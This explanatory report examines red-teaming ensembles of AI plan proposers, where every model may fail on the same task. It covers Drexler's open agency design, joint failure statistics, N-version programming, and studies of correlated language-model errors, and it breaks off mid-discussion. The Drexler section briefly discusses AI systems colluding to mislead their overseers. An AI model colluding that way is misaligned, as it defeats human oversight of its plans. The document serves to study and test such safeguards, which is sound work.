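# Red-teaming several AI plan proposers for simultaneous failure

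## Plan proposers, plan selection and simultaneous failure

In some designs for using AI on large tasks, several models plan the same job and a separate person or system chooses among the plans. This protects against one model's mistakes only when another model offers a sound plan. Red-teaming for simultaneous failure means deliberately searching for tasks where every model offers a bad plan, before anyone relies on the design. No published study appears to have run exactly this search on AI planners. Most of the relevant evidence comes from related work on question answering, mathematics, code and image classification, where success is easier to check than it is for a plan.

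A *task* consists of a goal, some constraints and background information. A *proposer* is a model, together with its prompt and tools, that receives a task and returns a plan. The *ensemble* is the set of proposers that receive the same task, and the *evaluator* is the separate person or system that compares their plans and selects or rejects them.

### The open agency model

Eric Drexler's *Notes on AI for complex, consequential problems* describes this design as the "open agency" model. He contrasts it with the model that has long dominated discussion of AI risk, in which a single agent holds its own goals, plans internally and acts on its plans. In an open agency, people state the goal in a prompt and generative models return a range of plans. Critics and comparison procedures that are independent of the proposers help select one. Other agents carry out the plan in small steps, under a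 budget and a schedule, while monitors report results that can lead to a revised plan. In his later essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, humans choose the plan, and AI systems advise them by looking for problems in the proposals. Drexler has in mind jobs such as building a factory or developing a drug, though he notes that travel planning already follows the same pattern.

By design, such a system rejects most plans. A bad proposal does little harm if somebody recognises it as bad, and Drexler adds that a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection.

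He also warns that the model describes roles and relationships but doesn't specify which systems fill them. One large model could in principle fill every role. Five proposers might therefore be five models from five companies or one model under five prompts, and these arrangements may give very different protection. If the evaluator is another copy of the same model, it may well overlook whatever the proposers overlooked.

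### What several proposers protect against

The simplest reason to use several proposers is that different systems produce different alternatives, which makes it more likely that at least one plan is good. Another is that if one system offers a misleading plan, a rival proposal or an independent critic may expose it. Drexler extends the argument to collusion, in which several AI systems cooperate to mislead their overseers. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* lists conditions that make collusion easier, including a small number of similar actors who communicate freely over many rounds. Collusion is harder when there are many dissimilar actors, the channels between them are narrow, and decisions are one-off. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a more recent restatement, concludes that trustworthiness can come from the structure of tasks and governance, without a guarantee that every component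 is reliable.

Whether this would hold for systems far more capable than their overseers is disputed. But proposers can also fail together without colluding. Five proposers that never communicate can all leave out the same step, for instance because they learned from similar material. Diversity helps against both problems, while narrow communication channels and one-off decisions hinder only collusion. An ensemble could therefore satisfy much of Drexler's list and still fail all at once.

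A reader's comment on Drexler's post points out that choosing one plan out of N conveys at most log₂ N bits of information about what the chooser wants. Even an impossible four billion proposals would yield only 32 bits, while a serious plan contains kilobytes. (For five proposers the limit is about 2.3 bits.) The commenter would rely less on selection and more on repeated feedback. As an objection to Drexler's whole model, this is weaker than it looks, because his design includes revision, and a single bit matters a great deal if it separates a safe plan from a lethal one. But it does show that nearly all of a plan's content comes from the proposers, and choosing among their plans cannot restore what all of them left out.

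### Joint failure, with an example

*Joint failure*, or simultaneous failure, occurs when every proposer in the ensemble returns a failed plan for the same task. A failed plan is, roughly, one that would miss the goal, break a constraint or cause harm if carried out. The plans can fail for different reasons. For example, one may run over budget while another skips a safety step.

In this invented example, which later sections reuse, a hospital pharmacy wants to move its dosing records to a new database. Five proposers receive the goal, a limit on downtime and a description of both databases. The old database stores each dose with its unit, either micrograms or milligrams. The new one stores only a number and treats it as milligrams. The five plans look quite different. One moves everything in a single night, one goes ward by ward, one starts with the least-used drugs, and the other two differ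 mainly in the software they would use. All five include a backup, a count of records before and after the move, and a way to return to the old system. None includes a check on units. A 50-microgram dose would arrive as 50 milligrams, a thousand times too much, and the record counts would still match.

What happens next depends on the evaluator, and there are three possible outcomes.

**The evaluator selects a bad plan, which causes harm.** Suppose the evaluator ranks the five plans by downtime, cost and ease of reversal, and picks the best. The wrong doses then go live, because none of the plans includes a unit check. If four plans had included one, the evaluator would have noticed that the fifth didn't. But comparing the plans can't expose an omission they all share, and the evaluator might even be reassured that they agree.

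Better ranking cannot help when every proposer fails on the same task. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) states that if a method returns one of its members' own answers, its accuracy cannot exceed one minus the rate at which all members are wrong on the same query. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) reaches the same limit by considering the proposer. If the proposer has no chance of generating a useful action, even a perfect selector cannot find one, and extra effort spent on judging does not change that. These results concern answers and actions that a grader can score, but the same reasoning applies fully to plans, because it depends only on the evaluator having to return something from the proposed set.

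**The evaluator rejects every plan.** The pharmacy then stays on its old database for another few weeks. This delay usually does less harm than carrying out a bad plan, though not if the old system is about to break down. To reject every plan, the evaluator must judge each one against the task as well as against the other plans, and it must be allowed to select none.

Asking the same proposers again after a rejection may work if each of them sometimes includes the unit check. If they never do, more attempts will produce more plans with the same omission. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* draws this distinction between an answer that a limited number of samples missed and one that no number of samples would reach. It helps if the evaluator explains its rejection, because the next request can then mention units, which gives the proposers a different and easier task.

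**The evaluator builds a sound plan from parts of several.** This is the most attractive outcome and the hardest to count on. In *Compute as Teacher*, Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2025) had a model read a set of candidate answers and write a new one, which they call synthesis. They argue that synthesis can combine correct parts of several candidates into an answer better than any of them, whereas selection can do no better than the best candidate. In their experiments, the new answer differed from the majority on 5–15% of questions and could be correct even when it matched no candidate. *LLMs Can Generate a Better Answer by Aggregating Their Own Responses* (2025) reports similar results on science questions and short programming problems, where a model given three wrong candidates sometimes still produced a correct solution.

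In a rescue of this kind, the model may have combined useful pieces of the candidates, or it may have ignored them and solved the problem from scratch. Accuracy figures alone cannot distinguish these explanations, but Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, measured whether seeing the candidates helps on balance. A small language model received competition mathematics problems with either four candidate solutions or none. When all four candidates were wrong, the model was right 15.5% of the time after reading them and 27.7% of the time without them, so reading the wrong attempts reduced accuracy on average. When the model with candidates gave a wrong answer, that answer matched one of theirs in 84.5% of cases on one benchmark and 89.2% on the other, compared with 37.1% and 50.6% for a model that had not seen them.

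It is unclear why accuracy fell. Solutions to unrelated problems also lowered it, so copying may be only part of the cause, and the statistical test rests on about twenty problems on which the two conditions differed. However, *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports similar behavior in a model trained specifically to combine candidate answers. Most of the model's successes were copies of a candidate that was already correct. When no candidate was correct, it tended to repeat the majority's error or make a new one, and most of the apparent exceptions came from answers in a format that the scoring program had failed to read.

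Recombination does work when the candidates contain the necessary parts. Farmanfarmaian also built a task whose answer was the sum of two numbers, each of which appeared in a different wrong candidate. The model succeeded 76.7% of the time when it could see the candidates and never when it couldn't. In the pharmacy example, none of the five plans contains a unit check, so recombining them can't produce one. The evaluator would have to think of the check itself, which amounts to acting as a sixth proposer. Recombination would help if one plan carried the old unit field across but never used it, while another had a pharmacist compare the numbers in a sample of old and new records but discarded the units first. Each plan would fail alone, but an evaluator that merged the two steps would catch the error.

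None of these experiments used plans, and their models had eight billion parameters or fewer, so their success rates are weak evidence about a current frontier system. Plans may suit recombination better than mathematics does, since a plan has many separable steps and one bad step can leave the rest usable. But steps from different plans can conflict, and nobody has examined the new plan that results from a merge. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reports a version of this problem on a benchmark of visual puzzles. The system's judge could combine parts of flawed solutions into a new one, but it wrote the finished grid directly instead of a program, so the system could not run its usual automatic check on the result.

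### Red-teaming the ensemble

NIST, the US standards institute, defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* in its glossary as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The *Glossary of Terms* from NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, adds that dedicated teams usually do this work using adversarial methods, meaning they try to make the system fail. CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* stresses that red-teaming is one phase of testing and does not replace the rest.

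Most red-teaming today targets a single model. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticises the field for concentrating on the flaws of individual models and overlooking behaviour that arises when models, users and their surroundings interact. A tester who takes the same approach to an ensemble of proposers might work through the five pharmacy planners one at a time, adjusting tasks until each planner fails, and end up with five lists of damaging tasks. Many of these tasks will exploit a quirk of one planner, such as a tendency to lose track of a very long background document. The other four may handle the same task well, which would leave the evaluator four sound plans to choose from. Such a failure is real and worth reporting to that planner's developer, but it reveals little about whether the safeguard holds.

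The opposite mistake is more serious. The database task might be one forgotten check among dozens on one planner's list, and the tester would have no reason to suspect that the other four planners forget it too. Running every listed task on all five planners would reveal some of these shared failures. But the tester designed each task to defeat one planner, so the lists may miss tasks that defeat all five.

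In a search for joint failure, testers give every task to the whole ensemble, and the *attacker*, the model or program that generates the tasks, succeeds only when all the plans fail. With five proposers, a task that leads every plan to omit the same unit check counts as a joint failure, even if a careful evaluator then rejects all five plans, whereas a task that causes serious errors in four plans but leaves the fifth sound is only a near miss. Testers therefore need to record the proposers' failure separately from the evaluator's response. Otherwise, a careful evaluator in the test could hide a weakness that a more hurried one would let through in use.

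## Measuring how often all proposers fail on the same task

The *joint failure rate*, β (beta), is the share of tasks, in a stated mix, on which every proposer returns a failed plan. Individual failure rates aren't enough to determine it. If five proposers each fail on one task in twenty, β could be one in twenty, because they all fail on the same tasks, or zero, because they never fail together.

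### From a single task to β

Language models generate text with some randomness, so a proposer that receives the same task a hundred times will write a hundred somewhat different plans. If 90 of its plans for the pharmacy's database move omit the unit check, its *per-task failure probability* on that task is about 0.9. The notation is pᵢ(x), for proposer i and task x. If all five proposers have a probability of 0.9, and their draws are independent once the task is fixed, all five plans fail with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Averaging this product over tasks gives the joint failure rate:

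β = average over tasks x of [p₁(x) × p₂(x) × … × pₙ(x)]

Testers have to state the mix of tasks because β depends on it. A hospital that mostly plans staff rotas and one that mostly moves databases may measure very different values of β for the same five proposers.

The same β can also describe different ensembles. It is 1% if all the proposers always fail on the same one task in a hundred and never fail on the rest. It is also about 1% if each of five proposers fails 40% of the time on every task. Asking again helps only in the second case, where failures are a matter of chance. Testers can tell the two ensembles apart only by drawing several plans from each proposer on the same task.

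The product in the formula assumes that proposers fail independently once the task is fixed. A tester who already knows every pᵢ(x) for the task should learn nothing about the second plan from seeing the first one fail. Proposers break this condition when they share something random besides the task, such as a search result or a version of the prompt. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found an example in models making Fermi estimates, which are rough guesses at a quantity. Some models' runs had used different versions of the prompt, and estimates from the same run shared that run's bias. Even after the analysis subtracted the average error on each question, the remaining errors correlated at up to 0.65. Testers can avoid the problem by treating the shared material as part of the task. They can also run the whole ensemble as it would run in deployment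 and count joint failures, which doesn't require assuming that the proposers are independent.

### Why proposers fail together without any contact

Software engineers met this problem in the 1980s with *N-version programming*, in which separate teams each write their own version of the same program and a voting mechanism compares the outputs. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that keeping the teams from speaking to each other does not guarantee that their programs fail independently, though many had hoped it would.

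Their argument takes only a few lines for two proposers that are alike, in the sense that both have the same failure probability p(x) on every task. Two draws from one model under one prompt fit this description. The formula for β becomes the average of p(x)². For any quantity, the average of the square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

β = (average of p)² + variance of p across tasks

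The first term is the joint failure rate we would see if the proposers failed independently. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if every task is equally hard. So if some tasks are harder than others, two similar proposers fail together more often than independence predicts, even if both are very reliable on average.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails together with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25. The difference is small because 0.4 and 0.6 are close together.

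Planning tasks probably vary much more. Suppose 90% of tasks are routine, with a failure probability of 1%, and 10% are hard, with a failure probability of 50%. Each proposer then fails on 5.9% of tasks overall. If two proposers failed independently, their joint failure rate would be 0.35%, but the actual rate is 2.5%, about seven times higher. With five such proposers, independence would give 7 joint failures in 10 million tasks, but the actual rate is about 3 in 1,000. Assuming independence now understates the rate by a factor of more than 4,000, up from about seven with two proposers, because the hard tasks account for nearly all of β and each extra proposer at best halves the risk on them.

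Eckhardt and Lee found the same pattern for majority voting, using an invented but plausible distribution of difficulty. If failures were independent, five program versions would be enough to bring the failure probability below one in a billion, but under their model it takes seventeen.

Their p(x) is the share of all possible programming teams whose version of the program would fail on input x. In a later review, *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) judged p(x) practically impossible to estimate, because someone would have to commission a large number of programs. This obstacle is much smaller for AI proposers, because a model can write a hundred plans for one task cheaply, and the main expense is grading them.

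*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) provides a recent example with language models. Copies of one model observed the same teammate in the cooperative card game Hanabi and answered a question about that teammate. Some teammates were harder to read than others, and this variation alone predicted joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the rate expected if the copies erred independently. For the quarter of teammates who had received no hint, most copies chose the first option listed. Planners might similarly fall back on the same default assumption when a task leaves out a fact they need.

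### Proposers with different weaknesses

Most ensembles would combine different models, whose hard tasks need not coincide. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to cover this case. For two proposers with failure probabilities p₁(x) and p₂(x),

β = (average of p₁) × (average of p₂) + covariance of p₁ and p₂ across tasks

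The covariance is positive if the proposers tend to struggle with the same tasks. Unlike the variance in the earlier formula, it can be negative. Suppose half of all tasks involve moving data and half involve scheduling. Proposer A fails on 10% of the data tasks and 30% of the scheduling tasks, while proposer B fails on 30% of the data tasks and 10% of the scheduling tasks. Each fails on 20% of tasks overall, so independence would give a joint failure rate of 4%. The actual rate is 3%, because each proposer is stronger on the tasks where the other is weaker. Two copies of A would fail together on 5% of tasks.

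This comparison generalises because the average of (p₁ − p₂)² can't be negative. Expanding the square shows that a mixed pair never has a higher joint failure rate than the average of the two matched pairs, AA and BB. Replacing a copy with a different but equally good proposer therefore tends to help, even when the covariance stays positive. For larger ensembles that need only one sound member, Littlewood and Miller proved that, other things being equal, it is best to use every available development method and spread them evenly. By analogy, an ensemble of five proposers drawn from three equally good model families would do better with a split of two, two and one than with three, one and one.

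This result depends on the proposers being equally good. A proposer with unusual weaknesses may fail so often that it adds less protection than a second copy of the best model. The result also doesn't extend to an evaluator who follows the majority. Littlewood and colleagues point out that greater diversity can make a two-out-of-three system worse.

Expecting negative covariance in practice would be unwise. Littlewood and colleagues describe two calculations from experimental data, in which the correlation was positive for the programs from John Knight and Nancy Leveson's experiment and negative for a second data set that they call rather contrived. Models that learned from overlapping text seem more likely to resemble the Knight and Leveson programs.

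### Why pairwise correlation does not determine β

Researchers often summarise an ensemble by its *pairwise error correlation*, ρ (rho), which measures how strongly two proposers' errors go together and is usually averaged over all pairs. ρ and the individual failure rates determine β for two proposers, but not for three or more, as Chen proves with a small example. The table shows two ensembles facing four equally common types of task.

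| Task type | Who fails in the first ensemble | Who fails in the second ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | A |
| 2 | A and B | B |
| 3 | A and C | C |
| 4 | B and C | A, B and C |

In both ensembles, each proposer fails on half of the tasks and each pair fails together on a quarter, as two independent proposers would, so every pairwise correlation is zero. But the number of proposers that fail on a task is always even in the first ensemble, which makes β zero, and always odd in the second, which makes β 25%. If all three proposers were fully independent, β would be 12.5%. The pairwise figures are identical in all three cases, so no calculation from them can distinguish the cases.

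The rate at which any two proposers fail on the same task is an upper limit on the rate at which all of them do. If even one pair has a very low joint failure rate, the rate for the whole ensemble must be at least as low.

Failures with a common cause are a more realistic version of the problem. Suppose 1% of tasks defeat all five proposers, perhaps because everything they learned from omits the same step. On the other 99%, each proposer fails independently 4% of the time. Each one then fails on 4.96% of tasks, and the joint failure rate is

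β = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.04⁵ ≈ 0.0100001

or just over 1%. If the failures were independent, with the same individual rates, β would be 0.0496⁵, about 3 in 10 million. The true figure is more than 30,000 times higher.

The correlation shows very little of this. In this ensemble ρ is about 0.19, lower than any of the averages Chen reports for real models, and a tester might reasonably take it as a sign of healthy diversity. Adding proposers doesn't help much. Two of them fail together on 1.16% of tasks and three on 1.01%, and β can't fall below 1% however many more proposers with the same blind spot are added.

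Another common summary is the *effective ensemble size*, the number of independent members equivalent to the actual ensemble. The standard formula, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), gives about 2.8 for these five proposers. Yet 2.8 independent proposers would fail together on only about 2 tasks in 10,000, compared with 100 here. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studies language models acting as judges, derives a ceiling on a panel's effective size from the average correlation. It cautions that this ceiling depends on a simplified model and is not a bound for every pattern of errors.

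More elaborate statistical models have the same problem. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) represents errors with a *Gaussian copula*. In its simplest form, each language model has a hidden score on every question, which combines a factor common to all the models with the model's own random noise. The model errs when this score crosses a threshold. Analysts can set the thresholds to match the individual error rates and the common factor to match the correlations, then calculate how often all the models should be wrong at once. Chen proves that, for any correlation below one, this prediction falls towards zero as the number of models grows. In the common-cause example the true rate would stay at 1%, so the prediction would become less accurate as models were added.

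### Measurements on current language models

Because ρ can't determine how often all proposers fail on the same task, testers have to count joint failures directly. Chen's single-author preprint of June 2026 is the largest attempt, covering 67 models from 21 providers. However, it covers answers to questions and programming problems rather than plans, and its best-known result has turned out to be wrong.

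The June version reported that all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems from the MATH-500 benchmark, giving a β of 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%). A copula with one common factor predicted 2.1%, and a version with a separate correlation for every pair of models predicted 2.3%. Chen interpreted the higher observed rate as evidence of a common cause that pairwise statistics cannot represent.

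In September, however, Chen published a correction on the project's web page, *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026). An audit had traced all 17 problems to evaluation errors, 16 to grading defects and one to a truncated answer. The corrected count is 0 of 330, which is consistent with any β up to about 1.1%. The same defects would also have raised the measured correlations, so the predictions of 2.1% and 2.3% are suspect too. The mathematical argument about ρ doesn't depend on these data and still holds.

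Anyone measuring joint failure should expect this kind of error. If a grader wrongly fails one model's answer, that model's accuracy drops slightly, but β usually doesn't change because some other model still passes. A defect in the question or its answer key, however, can cause every model to be marked wrong at once. Such defects may affect only a small share of a benchmark's questions and still account for all of its apparent joint failures.

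The table gives the corrected mathematics result and the other main measurements from the June preprint. The intervals are exact 95% confidence intervals for β.

| Test | Models | All models wrong | β | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, after the audit | 67 | 0 of 330 | 0% | 0–1.1% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 5 of 63 | 7.9% | 2.6–17.6% |
| GPQA, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | 0% | 0–2.8% |
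| GPQA, free response | 18 | 10 of 79 | 12.7% | 6.2–22.0% |

Chen also reported 13 joint failures on 298 harder mathematics problems. These problems came from the same family and were graded automatically in a similar way, so the result deserves little weight without its own audit.

The programming result is better protected against grading errors because Chen kept only problems for which the grader accepted a known correct solution, which removed 77 of the 140 candidates. The tests may still reject other correct programs. The result also depends on just five problems, so its interval is wide.

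GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, provides the most suggestive comparison for planning. The multiple-choice version produced no joint failures. When Chen removed the options and asked for free responses, all 18 models failed on the same 10 of 79 questions. Chen concludes that joint failure depends more on a task's format than on its subject.

This is plausibly because a model that doesn't know the answer can still pick the right option by luck. Eighteen models guessing blindly among four options would all miss only about once in 180 questions. A planner has no list of options to guess from, so planning should resemble the free-response version. If so, multiple-choice results will make an ensemble of planners look safer than it is.

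The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The two versions used different pools of models, and a smaller pool makes joint failure more likely in any format. Free responses were also harder to grade. A panel of five language models judged them by majority vote, and the count of joint failures depended heavily on that rule. Every model failed on 10 of the 79 questions under majority vote, but on only 3 if one judge's approval was enough and on 19 if all five had to approve. Chen also left out questions on which some model gave no usable answer. These were among the hardest, so leaving them out may have lowered the count. After what the audit found in MATH-500, it would be sensible to check the ten free-response failures by hand before relying on the 12.7%.

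Nobody appears to have published a comparable β for AI planners. It could be higher, since a long plan has more places to go wrong than a short answer, or lower, if graders accept many different plans as sound.

A low β also doesn't guarantee that the whole system works well. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions, and at least one model was right on 98.4% of them, so β was 1.6%. But a majority vote was right only 84.3% of the time, less than the best single model at 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so a popular mistake could outvote the correct answer. The majority vote was like a plan evaluator that has a sound proposal available on nearly every task but often picks a bad one.

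According to Chen, perfect selection can improve on the best single proposer by at most that proposer's failure rate minus β. In the common-cause example, this is 4.96% minus 1%, or 3.96 percentage points, so selection could remove at most about four-fifths of the best proposer's failures.

### The cost of random sampling

The most direct way to measure β is to draw n tasks at random from the intended mix, run the whole ensemble on each, and divide the number of joint failures, k, by n. Because k is often very small, the usual "plus or minus" formulas are unreliable, so Chen uses exact *Clopper–Pearson* limits. The upper limit is the value of β at which k or fewer joint failures would occur only 2.5% of the time. The lower limit is the value at which k or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. The interval between them contains the true β in at least 95% of repeated samples.

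The probability of seeing no joint failures in n tasks is (1 − β)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives a one-sided 95% upper limit on β of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n. After 300 tasks without a joint failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that β is below about 1%, and after 3,000, below about 0.1%.

The same formula shows how large a sample must be to find anything. If β is 1 in 10,000, a 95% chance of seeing at least one joint failure requires

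n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 30,000 tasks

Littlewood and colleagues give similar figures for safety-critical software. At 99% confidence, it takes about 4,600 failure-free trials to support a failure probability of at most 1 in 1,000, and about 46,000 to support 1 in 10,000. Engineers completed a test of this kind for the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain. A machine could check whether each response in that test was correct, but an expert may need half an hour or more to judge a plan for a hospital database or a chemical plant.

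Testers can reduce the work by grading in sequence. One sound plan rules out joint failure, so they can grade the most reliable proposer's plan first and move to the next proposer only if that plan fails. If each proposer fails about 5% of the time, 30,000 tasks would then need somewhat more than 30,000 gradings instead of 150,000. At half an hour each, that is still well over seven years of full-time work for one person. Testers who stop at the first sound plan also learn much less about the other proposers.

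Drawing more plans for each task is a poor substitute for testing more tasks. It gives a better estimate of each pᵢ(x), which helps when joint failures are partly a matter of chance. But if joint failures come from a few tasks on which every proposer always fails, a hundred draws on each of the other tasks won't reveal them. Testers also can't enlarge the sample by writing a thousand small variations on the pharmacy task, because the limits above assume that each task is a separate random draw, and the variations might all share one trap or all lack it.

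Even a sample of 30,000 tasks that contained one joint failure would reveal very little. The 95% interval for the joint failure rate would run from less than 1 in a million to about 1 in 5,400. The developers would also have only one example to learn from, and it wouldn't show how many other kinds of failure the sample had missed.

Failures this rare can still matter. If β is 1 in 10,000, an organisation that sends its ensemble 1,000 tasks a day would see a joint failure about every ten days, with only the evaluator left to catch it. This is the main argument for directed search. An attacker that can recognise promising tasks, such as those with a hidden mismatch of units, may find a joint failure in a few hundred attempts, where random sampling would need tens of thousands.

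Testers who search in this way cannot estimate β from what they find. Forty joint failures among 500 tasks do not imply a rate of 8% in use, because the attacker chose those tasks for their difficulty. A random sample of a few hundred or a few thousand tasks is still worth running alongside the search, both to catch common joint failures and to put an upper limit on β for the intended mix of tasks.

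## Choosing where to search from known causes of shared failure

A directed search requires some idea of which tasks are likely to make every proposer fail. Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts that joint failures concentrate on the harder tasks, but it doesn't explain what makes a task hard for everyone at once. The best evidence comes from experiments in which separate teams or models did the same job and researchers then examined their errors. Few of these experiments involved plans, so most of the evidence applies here only by analogy.

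### The same mistake in separately written programs

In the classic 1986 test, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson examined whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities, working without communicating, each wrote a program from the same specification to decide from radar readings whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 test cases and then ran on a million random ones. Several versions failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In a conclusion quoted by the engineering writer Jack Ganssle, Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, but only for the particular problem they used. Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the result, and Knight and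 Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

In 1990, Knight and Leveson, with Susan Brilliant, published an analysis of the faults behind the coincident failures. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), a few categories of fault accounted for most of the coincidences, and the most prominent involved specific geometric calculations. This is encouraging for anyone planning a search, because a few recurring causes are much easier to look for than many unrelated ones.

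Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the programmers. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, and each configuration wrote one program from the original specification. Forty-eight of the programs passed the same 200-case screening. On a million random cases, two or more of these 48 failed together 429 times, compared with the 115.36 expected if the programs failed independently.

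Most of the failures involved two of the specification's fifteen conditions, both of which ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The correct test uses the smallest circle that encloses the points. Many programs instead used the circle that passes through all three, which is often the same circle but is larger when the points form an obtuse triangle. A different failure came from an ambiguity in the specification, which leaves open which of two methods to use for measuring an angle. The methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different answers under the specification's rule for comparing nearly equal numbers.

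Ron and colleagues' counts suggest that the circle mistake mattered more than weaknesses in the specification, to which they attribute most of the errors. If 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 cases, and another two shared ten different ones, there would be 429 coincident failures. The same assumption gives exactly the number of three-program groups that they found to fail under majority voting (5,452 of 17,296), and the same average number of failures per group. The 419 cases almost certainly come from the circle conditions, since the programs in Rust failed on nothing else and still produced 419 coincident failures among themselves. The ambiguous angle rule can then explain only about ten, so in this experiment a familiar method that was nearly right caused far more coincident failures than unclear wording did.

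A program with the circle mistake fails on about 0.04% of random cases, so it has a 92% chance of passing the 200-case screening. A tester who knew to try obtuse triangles would have found the mistake almost immediately.

### What voting repaired and what it left

The same experiment is also the best argument for using several versions. When Ron and colleagues took a majority vote in every possible group of three programs, the mean number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs.

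Much of this improvement came from outvoting one bad program. It failed 10,469 times and contributes 218 to the single-program mean of 387.44, which would be about 173 without it. Voting handles such a program well because the other two programs in its group rarely share its faults, but it did not correct the circle mistake when two of the three programs had it. The worst group failed 419 times.

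A plan evaluator can do better than a vote, because it needs only one sound proposal. Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed, so no case made all 48 fail. But if three programs are chosen at random, there is about a 1 in 21 chance that all three make the circle mistake. Ron and colleagues used a single specification and one program per configuration, so these proportions may not hold elsewhere.

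### Different symptoms with one cause

A broader study from July 2026, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, is less favourable to redundancy. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems in five languages. Majority voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the gain that independent failures would have allowed. Even the strongest pair of models reached only 0.97, while the better of the two reached 0.98 alone.

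Changing the model helped most. With five versions, programs from different models achieved 44% of the possible gain, while programs from one model achieved only 24%. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, even though one of the three prompts called for unconventional solutions. An ensemble of one model under five prompts is therefore especially suspect.

The study also separated ordinary inputs from edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. Failures overlapped more on the edge cases. The measure of overlap, on which zero means independence, rose from 2.04 to 3.39.

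To find out why, Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 partly correct programs. For one problem, about how values were arranged on a grid, the 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most shared the underlying fault of relying on overall quantities such as the grid's dimensions and ignoring the arrangement. Testers who sort failed plans by their visible symptoms could likewise mistake one shared fault for several. For example, one pharmacy plan might fail in the children's ward and another in intensive care because both lack a unit check.

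These results probably understate how often all versions fail. Nogueira and colleagues excluded 824 problems as too difficult because most programs did badly on them, and joint failure is most likely on those problems. They also left out the largest frontier models.

### Why accurate models agree on wrong answers

Better models fail less often, but their failures may be alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models picked the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong. The average was 60% across 71 models on one leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

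Models from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after accounting for shared developer and architecture. On the leaderboard with 71 models, a model one standard deviation more accurate agreed with others about 5.5 percentage points more often, while sharing a developer added 2.2 points. On the other leaderboard, developer and architecture mattered more than accuracy.

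Kim and colleagues did not establish why accuracy has this effect. They suggest that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, so more accurate models tend to choose the same nearly correct answer. They also cite evidence that different models develop similar internal representations. Another possible explanation is that some of the shared "errors" are correct answers. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found 160 questions in a large multiple-choice test that all 37 models missed. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same "wrong" option, and in six of those cases either the answer key was mistaken or more than one option was right. Accurate models make few real errors, so faulty answer keys account for a larger share of their apparent errors.

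Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite in code, where stronger models failed less like the others. The two results are compatible, because a model writing code has no list of tempting options to choose from. The agreement that Kim and colleagues measured also doesn't determine β, since two models could give the same answer whenever both are wrong, yet rarely both be wrong.

Shared mistakes also explain why the 15-model vote in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* scored below the best single model. The benchmark's list of its ten hardest questions is more useful for choosing test tasks because it gives a likely cause for each. Two questions depended on a resolution that the models were not given. Others involved a ruling too recent for the models' training data, a contested doctrine or ambiguous wording, and one question was defective. Two of the five questions that every model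 missed had "both" or "none" as the right answer. The models tended to choose a concrete option instead, much as a planner might propose a plan when it should report that the goal cannot be met as stated.

### Proposers that only sound different

Testers might hope to judge an ensemble's diversity by reading its output. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested two ways of doing this automatically. They collected about 190,000 answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared every pair of models. One measure was the distance between the answers' meanings, as judged by a small language model. The other used file compression:

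distance = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

Here C(x) is the compressed size of text x, and xy is the two texts joined together. If the texts share many patterns, having one helps compress the other, so the distance is small. Tieman and Markou also shuffled the bytes of each answer, measured the distance again, and removed whatever the shuffled texts could explain. What remained reflected how a model orders its text rather than which characters it uses. This correction was essential because greater uncorrected distance was associated with slightly *more* shared failure.

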